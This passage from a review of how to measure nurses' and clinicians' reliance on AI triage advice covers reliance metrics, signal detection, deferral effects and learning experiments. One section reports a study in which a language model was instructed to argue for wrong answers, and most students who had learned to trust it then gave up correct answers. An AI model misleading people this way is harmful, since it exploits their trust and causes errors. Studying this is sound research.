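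Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did take account of it. Ten used a simple definition: people should end up with the AI's answer when it is right and a different one when it is wrong. This definition counts reliance that never happened. If a nurse and the AI independently choose the correct triage level, the case counts as appropriate reliance. If they independently make the same mistake, it counts as over-reliance, even though the nurse would have made that mistake without the AI.

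If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more also tends to raise a combined score, even if they don't judge its advice any better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

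### Three nurses

Suppose a nurse and an AI each assess the same 1,000 patients, and they disagree on 200. The AI is right in 120 of these cases, the nurse in 60 and neither in 20. The nurse then sees the AI's advice and may switch to it where they disagree, but changes nothing where they agree.

Nurse A always switches. Nurse B switches in 90 of the 120 cases where the AI is right, 15 of the 60 where the nurse is right, and 10 of the 20 where neither is. Nurse C switches as often as B, in 57.5% of disagreements, but at random.

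| | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 100% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Errors corrected by switching | 120 | 90 | 69 |
| Errors caused by switching | 60 | 15 | 34.5 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 60 | 75 | 34.5 |
| Switched when the AI was right and the nurse wrong | 100% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Held firm when the nurse was right and the AI wrong | 0% | 75% | 42.5% |

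Nurses B and C have the same agreement rate and the same switch fraction, but B gains more than twice as much from the advice. The difference comes from the rates in the last two rows of the table, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used these rates.

Neither rate means much without the other, because Nurse A scores perfectly on switching and a nurse who ignored the AI would score perfectly on holding firm. If a nurse switches without regard to who is right, the two rates add up to 100%, as they do for A and C. B's rates add up to 150%, so B must be responding to something that distinguishes good advice from bad.

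*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio is 3 for B and 1 for both A and C. But a nurse who switched in only 6 of the 120 cases and 1 of the 60 would also have a ratio of 3, with a net gain of just five decisions, so the ratio is best read alongside the net gain.

Nurse A does better than Nurse C with no discrimination, because this AI is right more often than the nurse. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve on their own performance by always following a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why a human is involved. A harder test is whether the nurse and the AI together do better than either would alone, and only Nurse B passes it.

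### Separating skill from willingness

Two things determine how often a nurse switches: how well the nurse can tell good advice from bad, and how willing the nurse is to take advice in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well observers pick out a faint signal from noise, gives each its own number. Let H be the rate at which someone follows correct advice that contradicts their own view, and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice that does so. Then

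d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. The bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting advice and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting it.

Nurse B, with an H of 75% and an F of 25%, has a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0. Nurse C has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.19. Nurse A's figures need a statistical correction because Z(100%) is infinite. The theory also fits triage slightly imperfectly, because with five levels the nurse and the AI can both be wrong. If the 20 cases where neither was right are counted as wrong advice, Nurse B's d′ falls to 1.16.

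Nurse B would do better to lean towards the AI than to have a neutral bias, because the AI is right twice as often as the nurse in these disagreements. With the same d′ and a c of about −0.51, B would follow 88% of the correct advice and 44% of the wrong advice, and the net gain would rise from 75 to about 80.

Real users often rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical (two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy). When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to switch. In every 1,000 decisions, there were roughly 210 disagreements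 in which the AI was right and 130 in which it was wrong. On those figures, people gained about 45 correct decisions from the advice, and would have gained 80 by always taking it. None of the tasks was triage, but the result is evidence against assuming that over-reliance is always the larger problem.

Signal detection can also describe the clinical decision itself, with a "hit" meaning an urgent patient whom the nurse recognises as urgent. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) applied it to the decisions of 290 British volunteers, who judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. Volunteers who saw an AI recommendation were about as accurate as those without AI, but they needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present, so their errors shifted from misses towards false alarms. At triage, a similar shift would move errors between under-triage and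 over-triage, and an accuracy figure would not show it.

### What the nurse believes about the AI

The measures so far describe what people do. Researchers can also test what people have learned about the AI by asking them to estimate how often it is right at each of its confidence levels, then comparing those estimates with its actual accuracy.

Clinicians' estimates of an AI's accuracy need to be measured separately at each confidence level, because errors can cancel out in an overall estimate. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of its high-confidence cases and 70% of its medium-confidence cases, with equal numbers of each. A nurse who believes it is right 80% of the time at both levels is correct on average, but underestimates it by 10 points on high-confidence cases and overestimates it by 10 points on medium-confidence cases. If the nurse is right on 85% of the high-confidence cases and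 75% of the medium-confidence cases, this belief will lead the nurse to overrule the AI on high-confidence cases, where the AI is more accurate, and follow it on medium-confidence cases, where the nurse is more accurate.

For a system that defers, we can also ask how often it would have been right on the cases it hands back. Bondi and colleagues' wildlife model would have been right on more than half of them, though a nurse may assume that a system would hardly ever be right on the cases it defers.

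A nurse's beliefs about the AI's accuracy and decisions about when to rely on it can go wrong separately, and the remedies differ. Better information about accuracy would help a nurse who misjudges it, but not one who accepts the AI's triage levels to save time.

### The best achievable use of the advice

A net gain of 75 means little without knowing how much was available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. In net correct decisions over the nurse working alone, their quantities are:

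- **The baseline**, the better of two blunt policies, always keeping one's own answer and always taking the AI's. Here it is 60, which is Nurse A's score.
- **The benchmark**, the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case. It is 120 if the information always reveals who is right.
- **The benchmark at a fixed reliance level**, the ideal score for someone who switches exactly as often as the real person. Nurses B and C each switch 115 times, and the best 115 switches would all be among the 120 correct recommendations, so this is 115.
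- **The person's actual score**, 75 for Nurse B and 34.5 for Nurse C.

Choosing case by case could add at most 60, the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, so losses are measured as a share of that distance. Nurse B loses (120 − 115)/60, or 8%, by switching slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. B loses another (115 − 75)/60, or 67%, by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Nurse C has the same reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 134%, which leaves C below the baseline. Nurse A has a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss.

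This split helps identify what to fix. Nurse B needs help recognising which recommendations are wrong, and urging B to trust the AI more or less would achieve little. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the American law-school entrance test. Most of the loss came from participants accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Participants also accepted it too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the loss.

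The benchmark is hard to define. A score of 120 assumes that somebody at the triage desk could have known in every case who was right. Suppose the only useful clue is the type of patient. In 130 disagreements over patients with clear symptoms, the AI is right in 100 and the nurse in 20. In another 70, over older patients with vague complaints, the AI is right in 20 and the nurse in 40. The best policy is then to follow the AI in the first group and ignore it in the second, for a gain of 80. By this benchmark, Nurse B captured 15 of the 20 decisions available above the baseline, rather than 15 of 60. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound from hindsight and a lower bound from groups of similar cases. The two bounds can be far enough apart to change how a nurse is judged.

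### When some errors matter more

The scores so far count every error equally. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, points out that many of the experiments it covers also used overall accuracy as their only measure of performance.

Weighting errors by their consequences can reverse the ranking of the three nurses. Suppose that, of the 120 cases where the AI is right, the nurse had under-triaged 60 and over-triaged 60. Suppose also that the AI is cautious, so that 50 of its 60 errors are too urgent and 10 are not urgent enough. Nurse B dislikes being told to escalate, and all 30 of the correct recommendations that B rejects are to escalate. Of the 15 wrong recommendations that B accepts, 5 are not urgent enough. For simplicity, assume that switching does not change the consequences in the other 20 cases.

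| | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net under-triage errors avoided | 50 | 25 | 28.75 |
| Net over-triage errors avoided | 10 | 50 | 5.75 |
| Benefit if both errors cost 1 | 60 | 75 | 34.5 |
| Benefit if under-triage costs 10 | 510 | 300 | 293.25 |

If under-triage is more than 1.6 times as harmful as over-triage, Nurse A's blind acceptance does more good than Nurse B's judgement. Above about 11.8 times, even random switching does more good than Nurse B's judgement. These comparisons depend on the direction of the AI's errors. If 50 of its 60 errors were not urgent enough and 10 were too urgent, Nurse A's benefit would be only 150 when under-triage is 10 times as harmful, well below Nurse B's. A study should therefore report every reliance measure separately for advice to raise the urgency level and advice to lower it.

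### Measuring the response to a deferral

A deferral gives the nurse no advice to switch to, so there is no switching rate to calculate. The relevant measure is whether the nurse decides differently because the system deferred.

To measure how deferral affects nurses' triage decisions, researchers can compare deferred cases with the same kinds of case triaged without AI. Comparing deferred cases with the rest would not isolate this effect, because a system defers on cases that are unusual or hard. Researchers randomly assign nurses to two groups. One group uses the real system, while the other works without AI as the model runs unseen in the background and marks the patients on whom it would have deferred. The researchers then compare the groups only on patients for whom the system deferred or would have deferred, and count missed cases and false alarms separately.

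Suppose each group has 300 such patients, 60 of them urgent. These figures are invented.

| | No AI | "No recommendation, clinician to decide" |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed | 12 of 60 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| False alarms | 24 of 240 (10%) | 12 of 240 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 90% |

Accuracy has gone up, but 50% more urgent patients have gone back to the waiting room. If "hit" means recognising an urgent patient, d′ is almost unchanged, at 2.12 without AI and 2.17 with the deferral message, while c rises from 0.22 to 0.56. The nurses distinguish urgent patients from others as well as before, but they now want more evidence before escalating. We would expect this pattern if they take "no recommendation" to mean that nothing is wrong.

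This design still mixes the effect of the deferral message with the effect of seeing recommendations on other patients during the shift, because nurses in the second group experience both. To separate them, a third group could see those recommendations but get an ordinary blank screen, with no message, on the deferred cases.

Splitting results by the AI's confidence needs care even without a deferral message. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* split radiologists' results this way and found that they were least accurate on images the AI most confidently rated low-risk, because they raised so many false alarms. But where almost nobody has the disease, nearly all the mistakes a radiologist can make are false alarms. To see whether the AI has changed anything, researchers need to compare these results with unaided decisions on the same kind of case.

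### What a convincing study needs

Measuring reliance requires recording the clinician's own judgement before the AI's advice appears, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, which could partly explain why Berger and colleagues found so much resistance to good advice. Recording a first judgement also adds time to a triage assessment that may last under two minutes. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a first judgement on a random sample of patients and check whether final decisions differ for the others.

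Researchers should know which of the AI's answers are wrong, and errors should be about as common as they would be in use. Many experiments make them much more frequent. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which physicians in one group received flawed suggestions on three of six written cases. Seeing an error in every other case may make people suspicious in a way that seeing one a day does not. However, studies with realistic error rates need many patients. The three-nurse example needed 1,000 patients to produce 60 cases in which the nurse was right and the AI wrong. With 60 cases, the margin of error on Nurse B's 75% is about 11 percentage points either way, and halving it would take 4,000 patients.

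Somebody independent must decide the correct triage level. A panel of experienced triage nurses could do this from the record, provided they see neither the original nurse's choice nor the AI's recommendation. The patient's later outcome is a useful check but a poor standard on its own, because the triage level can affect the outcome.

Learning takes time, so a study should measure the same clinicians repeatedly over weeks. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people. If nurses hold firm more often over time, that would suggest they are discovering where the system fails, while a decline would suggest complacency. The study should then continue after the model changes. A nurse who has learned to overrule the old version on elderly patients will be wrong to keep doing so if the new version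 has fixed that weakness, and may not notice if the new version has a weakness with children.

Finally, the study needs to measure patient outcomes, such as time to treatment and deterioration in the waiting room. Better-calibrated reliance may not improve these outcomes where another safeguard already limits the harm, as the rule on prompt electrocardiograms did in the Californian hospitals.

Researchers can obtain known errors by inserting them deliberately, but this is very hard to justify in live care. A false "level 4" rating could lead a nurse to send a patient with sepsis back to the waiting room for two hours. The patient gains nothing from the false rating and can rarely consent to it. Correcting it a few seconds later would reduce the danger but would still distract the nurse, and staff who learned of the practice might stop trusting the system.

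Each alternative has a drawback. Written cases and simulated patients let researchers set any error rate, but they don't reproduce a crowded waiting room. Nurses can work through old cases off shift, with the AI's actual mistakes on them. In live care, researchers can wait for the AI to make errors and have the panel identify them afterwards, which is slow but realistic. They can also randomize whether the nurse sees the AI's advice, which measures the effect on patients directly and is ethically acceptable as long as nobody knows whether the advice helps.

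### The case against reliance studies

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies of clinical AI focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance at the AI's own task (TRAP). One of their objections is that these studies make people accept or reject a recommendation, while clinicians often accept only part of it or let it influence them in other ways. Experiments also tend to show the advice after the clinician has reviewed the case, whereas in a hospital it might arrive as an alert or after the clinician has placed the order.

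They also object that the AI's task is usually only part of what the clinician is trying to do. A wrong suggestion might prompt an extra test that helps, and a tool may be useful for something its designers never intended, such as explaining a decision to a colleague. A study that records only the final diagnosis will miss these effects.

At triage, for example, a nurse might keep a patient at level 3 against a recommendation of level 2, but be uneasy enough to repeat the vital signs after fifteen minutes. On every measure in this section, the nurse rejected the advice, even though it may have mattered for the patient by prompting the repeat check.

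Mingels and Penders (2026) give the argument some support in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. They reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that clinicians learn about these systems by experimenting with them in practice. The clinicians valued new insights that fitted the context, whereas developers put more weight on performance figures. But interviews cannot show whether the clinicians' impressions were correct, and a tool that staff find helpful may still lead them into error.

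Despite these objections, triage suits reliance measures unusually well. The nurse must choose one level from a short list, the AI recommends a level from the same list, and the level affects how long the patient waits. Researchers can add much of what the critics want by recording the nurse's other actions, such as repeating a measurement or calling a doctor. Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon the measures entirely, but ask for more realistic settings and attention to clinicians' wider goals. Their objections are stronger for a chatbot that discusses a patient at length than for a system that only displays a triage level.

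### How accurate does the AI have to be?

If clinicians will follow some wrong advice whatever happens, a hospital might reasonably ask how accurate an AI must be before the resulting errors are tolerable. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to answer this with a simulation. It has two equations:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

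error = reliance × (1 − A)

A is the AI's accuracy and C is the complexity of the task, both from 0 to 1, and E is the nurse's experience in years divided by ten. For a new nurse on a complex task with an AI that is right 70% of the time, reliance is 0.88, and multiplying this by the AI's 30% failure rate gives an error rate of about 26%. To bring the error rate below 10%, the AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, 81% would be enough.

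These numbers are less solid than they look, and none of the data behind them came from nurses. Tajima fitted the first two coefficients to nine data points from experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again, and chose the other four on theoretical grounds. Tajima acknowledges this and presents the thresholds as illustrations, more useful for comparing types of user and task than as exact targets.

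The simulation also has the same weakness as the agreement rate. Most of the nine data points measure how often people's final answers matched the AI's, so they include people who would have given the same answer anyway. The main equation then applies the same reliance to right and wrong advice, so every simulated nurse behaves like Nurse C. When Tajima halved the error from following wrong advice, to represent clinicians catching more of it, the AI accuracy needed to keep a new nurse's errors on complex tasks below 20% fell from 78% to 52%.

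The main equation assumes, too, that a nurse who overrules the AI is always right. Tajima relaxed this in a second version:

error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

where R is reliance and p is the nurse's own accuracy. New nurses on complex tasks hardly overrule the AI, so their threshold barely moves. With a p of 0.6, the level needed for errors below 10% rises from 89% to 92%. The experienced nurse on a simple task is a different matter. Even with a perfect AI, this nurse would overrule it 43% of the time, and with a p of 0.6 would be wrong in 17% of all cases. No improvement in the AI can bring that below 10%. A p of 0.6 is not far-fetched, since it is about what Jordi and colleagues found among Swiss nurses.

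### Relative accuracy and overlapping errors

An absolute error target doesn't account for how often clinicians would be wrong without the AI. A 26% error rate is alarming if the nurse alone would have been wrong 10% of the time, but an improvement if the nurse would have been wrong 40% of the time. In a 2026 reply to the Lahore trial, Laura Zwaan and colleagues proposed a framework based on how accurate the AI is relative to the clinician and how much their errors overlap.

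The three-nurse example shows why accuracy alone is not enough to measure calibrated reliance. Suppose the nurse and the AI were both right in 640 of the 800 cases on which they agreed. The nurse working alone is then right in 700 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI in 760. The same totals could occur with very different amounts of overlap between the cases each gets right.

| Overlap of errors | Only the AI right | Only the nurse right | Both wrong | Correct if the nurse always follows the AI | Best possible |
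|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 228 | 168 | 72 | 760 | 928 |
| As in the example | 120 | 60 | 180 | 760 | 820 |
| Complete | 60 | 0 | 240 | 760 | 760 |

With complete overlap, a nurse working alone would have made all of the AI's mistakes, so accepting wrong advice does no extra harm and the nurse does best by always following the AI. With little overlap, following the AI would replace a correct decision with a wrong one in 168 cases, so good judgement about when to overrule it matters a great deal. The rate of "wrong advice accepted" could be the same in both situations.

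This also limits what researchers can learn from planted errors. When they choose the AI's mistakes, they also determine how much those mistakes overlap with clinicians' own, and they may pick errors that clinicians would never make themselves. Natural errors seem to overlap more, because some cases are hard for everybody. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and one person had the right answer, a second person working independently gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time.

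Researchers disagree about whether clinician and AI together should be compared with the clinician alone or with the AI alone. Zwaan and Adam Rodman, writing in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, want to know whether the two together reason better than the clinician alone, according to *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a news report on their article. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* uses a higher standard, the performance of AI alone. According to the trade magazine *Medical Economics*, the essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also does better than the two combined, so a clinician who corrects it is likely to make care worse. That would follow if clinicians discriminate poorly or also get wrong most of the cases the AI gets wrong, but not for Nurse B, who improves on a more accurate AI by overruling it in the right cases.

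Both quantities vary by type of patient, and the overlap may be especially large for groups such as frequent visitors. Measures that look only at disagreements miss the 160 cases in which the nurse and the AI agree on the wrong level. Identifying these cases requires an independent standard. To tell whether the AI contributed to the nurse's error, researchers also need the nurse's unaided judgement, which is harder to collect once every triage screen shows a recommendation.

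## Laboratory experiments on learning when to believe an AI

Triage nurses rarely have figures for how often an AI system is right about each kind of patient, so most of what they know about its weaknesses has to come from using it. Three papers from 2026 study this kind of learning by showing lay people, mostly students and online volunteers, an AI's answers one after another and recording how their reliance changes. People learned quickly when they found out after every answer whether the AI was right, but their reliance barely changed without that feedback. Most triage staff work in conditions closer to those without feedback.

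### Learning to read an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) recruited 200 adults online for a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI had judged more numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They said whether they thought the AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. There were equally many dots of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, so either always or never believing it would score 50%.

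Each participant worked with one of four AIs, chosen at random. The typical confidence levels below are medians, calculated from the published settings.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
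| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the standard AI, participants at first believed 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the end, they believed 90% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well someone tells good advice from bad, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2.

People found the reversed AI much harder to work with because its high confidence meant that it was probably wrong. Of those who worked with it, 44% failed to get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other three AIs.

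The experiment made learning easier than it would be with a real system. With the published settings, the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when its stated confidence was 80%, 26% of the time when it was 70%, and 1% of the time when it was 60%. Participants only had to find the confidence level above which the AI was usually right, and an ideal observer would have scored 97%. The confidence scores of real models, such as Bondi and colleagues' wildlife model, seldom separate right answers from wrong ones so clearly.

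### One update, step by step

Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to these decisions. It assumes that a participant turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into a personal estimate, v, of how likely the AI is to be right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats higher confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right.

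After each trial the participant compares the estimate with what happened. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The error is δ = g − v, and it changes both quantities:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, can differ after right and wrong answers.

For example, someone who has just encountered the overconfident AI might have a b of 0.62 and a w of 0.6, close to the fitted starting values. The AI reports 70% confidence.

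1. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.13. This corresponds to a v of 76%.
2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so δ is −0.76.
3. After a wrong answer from this AI, the fitted learning rates are 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Baseline trust falls to 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.76 = 0.27, and sensitivity falls to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.76 × 0.85 = 0.57.
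4. The next time the AI states 70%, the participant thinks it is 68% likely to be right.

By the fiftieth trial, average baseline trust in this AI had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to nearly 3. Participants had learned to believe only its most confident answers. Overall, the model's predictions matched 75% of people's decisions.

The single mistake in the example also lowers the participant's trust in answers given with 90% confidence, from 87% to 82%, because the model uses the same b for all cases. A nurse who learned only in this way would trust the system slightly less for every patient after it made a mistake about an elderly one. Calibrated reliance requires learning which patients the system gets wrong. The dots had no features from which participants could learn this kind of distinction, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would learn it.

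The fitted values also suggest why some people never learned to use the reversed AI. Learners and non-learners both tended to start by expecting high confidence to mean high accuracy. After a wrong answer, learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners. The non-learners ended with a sensitivity of almost exactly zero, so they had stopped using the confidence figure but had not worked out that high confidence meant low accuracy. A nurse who at first reads a deferral as reassurance might face a similar problem, because the nurse would have to reinterpret the signal, not just change how much weight to give it.

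### Advisers that are always wrong

Li and Steyvers always gave feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested what happens without it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser before answering again. In most conditions the adviser was a large language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. During the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one for each half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

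In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of students, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In a second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. The unhelpful adviser now persuaded students about as often as the helpful one, even though it had just given four wrong answers in a row.

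The third experiment, a harder test, randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer.

| Form of advice | Adviser's record so far | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
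|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser. But without feedback, people showed no sign of being able to tell a bad adviser from a good one.

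Anyone who switched gave up a correct answer, so every percentage in this table is an error rate. The 67% is rather worrying because feedback had accurately taught these students that the adviser was good, and most of them then followed its first piece of wrong advice. Students who had the same adviser but no feedback did so much less often. A triage system that is nearly always right is more like the helpful adviser than the unhelpful one, so good feedback could make nurses more likely to follow the system's rare errors, even as it improves their decisions on average.

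Jones and colleagues found that people mostly relied heavily on an adviser from the start and relied on it less only when they learned of its errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the adviser proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked to either a language model or another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% adopted the language model's answer and 50% adopted the human's. By the last conversation, 90% adopted the language model's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been wrong half the time.

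Some participants without feedback did sense that something was wrong. In the second experiment, they switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer in 53% of early disagreements, compared with 83% for the helpful one. They also rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed the two equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A nurse might similarly overrule a triage level but still trust the system an hour later.

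A triage screen that shows "level 3" is much more like a one-line hint than a conversation, so clinicians may rely on it less than the conversation figures suggest. Far fewer people changed their minds after a hint, which fits the reluctance to take good advice that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Reliance might be closer to the conversation figures if the system explained its recommendation in fluent sentences.

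There is also reason to expect experienced nurses to do better than these students, since they will often be sure of their first answer. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 90% sure of their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. However, nurses gain most from advice on unfamiliar cases, where they are less likely to be sure and this advantage is smallest.

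The participants also had no financial stake in the answers and held only five short conversations. The unhelpful advisers were deliberately trying to mislead them, whereas a triage model's errors are unintentional and come without arguments to support them.

### When feedback fails to change anything

Even people who receive feedback may not use it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, participants left this estimate unchanged.

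To judge how far it should have moved, the researchers used a standard rule for combining an existing belief with new evidence. After s successes and f failures, the belief should be

(N × p₀ + s) / (N + s + f)

where p₀ is the starting belief and N is the number of past cases that the belief is worth. Someone who starts at 70%, with a belief worth ten cases, should drop to 7/11, or about 64%, after one failure. On average, reports moved about half as far as this rule required. But among the reports that moved at all, the response was about 95% of the required size. The average therefore gives a misleading picture of people who all learn at half speed, when it actually mixes many reports that stayed put with a smaller number that moved by roughly the right amount. The 95% figure is only descriptive, because it comes from trials selected for having moved.

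Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in 30 trials, although the feedback they received was as surprising as everyone else's. At the end of a task, their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 points for the other participants. The two groups had started about equally far off.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways feedback can fail: it may leave the belief unchanged, change it too little, or change it without affecting reliance. Suppose a nurse who thinks the system is 90% accurate learns of several misses that should lower the estimate to 80%. The nurse might stay at 90%, move to 88%, or move to 80% but still accept every triage level the system assigns. A researcher who recorded only the nurse's decisions could not tell these failures apart. The third occurred in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students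 rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% still adopted its answer.

A number on a slider measures belief imperfectly because people round, get tired, or don't bother to report small changes. Sometimes the belief itself should hardly change. If a nurse's estimate of 90% rests on 200 earlier patients, one more failure should lower it only to 89.6%, so single mistakes at triage matter mainly when someone adds them up.

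### What triage staff find out

In all the experiments with feedback, participants received the correct answer within moments on every case, whatever they had decided. In triage, feedback is neither immediate nor guaranteed, and it depends on what the nurse decided. The nurse sends the patient through or back to the waiting room and turns to the next one, and the diagnosis may come hours later from a doctor on another ward.

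*Structural empowerment of triage nurses in the redirection of low-acuity patients* (Guechi, Noire and colleagues, 2026) is a study of nurses in Fribourg, Switzerland, who can send people with minor problems to a general practitioner instead. The nurses described real autonomy but little information about results. One said, "We don't get any feedback," and another did not always know whether the patients had received proper care afterwards. The study was small, with 23 questionnaires and eight interviews at one hospital, and patients who leave the building are especially hard to follow.

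Emergency doctors also have trouble finding out what happened to their patients. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (Strauss, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes doctors at two Johns Hopkins emergency departments who kept handwritten lists of patients to look up later. One doctor, who carried a list in a pocket, could keep track of only a couple of patients per shift. The outcomes doctors heard about without looking them up were mostly bad.

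The evidence on feedback for ambulance crews is more mixed. In *Prevalence, predictors and outcomes of self-reported feedback for EMS professionals*, a British diary study, 71.9% of 299 staff had received some feedback in the previous month. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* counted 40 British feedback schemes, 36 of which covered what happened to patients. But *Missed opportunities of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* collected 538 diary entries about feedback crews received and 374 about times they wanted feedback and got none. People who volunteer for a diary study about feedback may also be unusually keen to seek it.

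Feedback can be slow even where a service exists. Patton and Menzies's *Feedback for pre-hospital practitioners* describes a Dublin service that answered ambulance crews' requests by telephone. It received 282 requests in its first year, and answers came on average 23 days after the patient arrived. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 79% of the ambulance staff who said a hospital diagnosis would help their work wanted it as soon as possible. The *FPHC Wellbeing Charter*, which covers British prehospital clinicians, attributes the shortage of feedback mainly to limited resources and worries about sharing patient information.

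If nurses behave like the students, missing feedback alone would leave their reliance roughly where it started. Selective feedback could mislead them. Suppose a system marks 1,000 patients as safe to wait, and 990 of them are fine. The nurse hears about eight of the ten who deteriorate, because colleagues talk about them, and by chance about 12 of the others. In the cases the nurse hears about, the system was right 12 times out of 20, or 60%, although it was right 99% of the time overall. Few people will tell the nurse when a patient the system wanted to escalate turns out to have something minor, such as indigestion. A nurse who learned from such news would therefore put too much trust in advice to escalate and too little in advice to wait, which would increase over-triage.

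Even complete feedback would leave some cases unclear, because early treatment can prevent the deterioration that would have shown whether the nurse or the system was right.

### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

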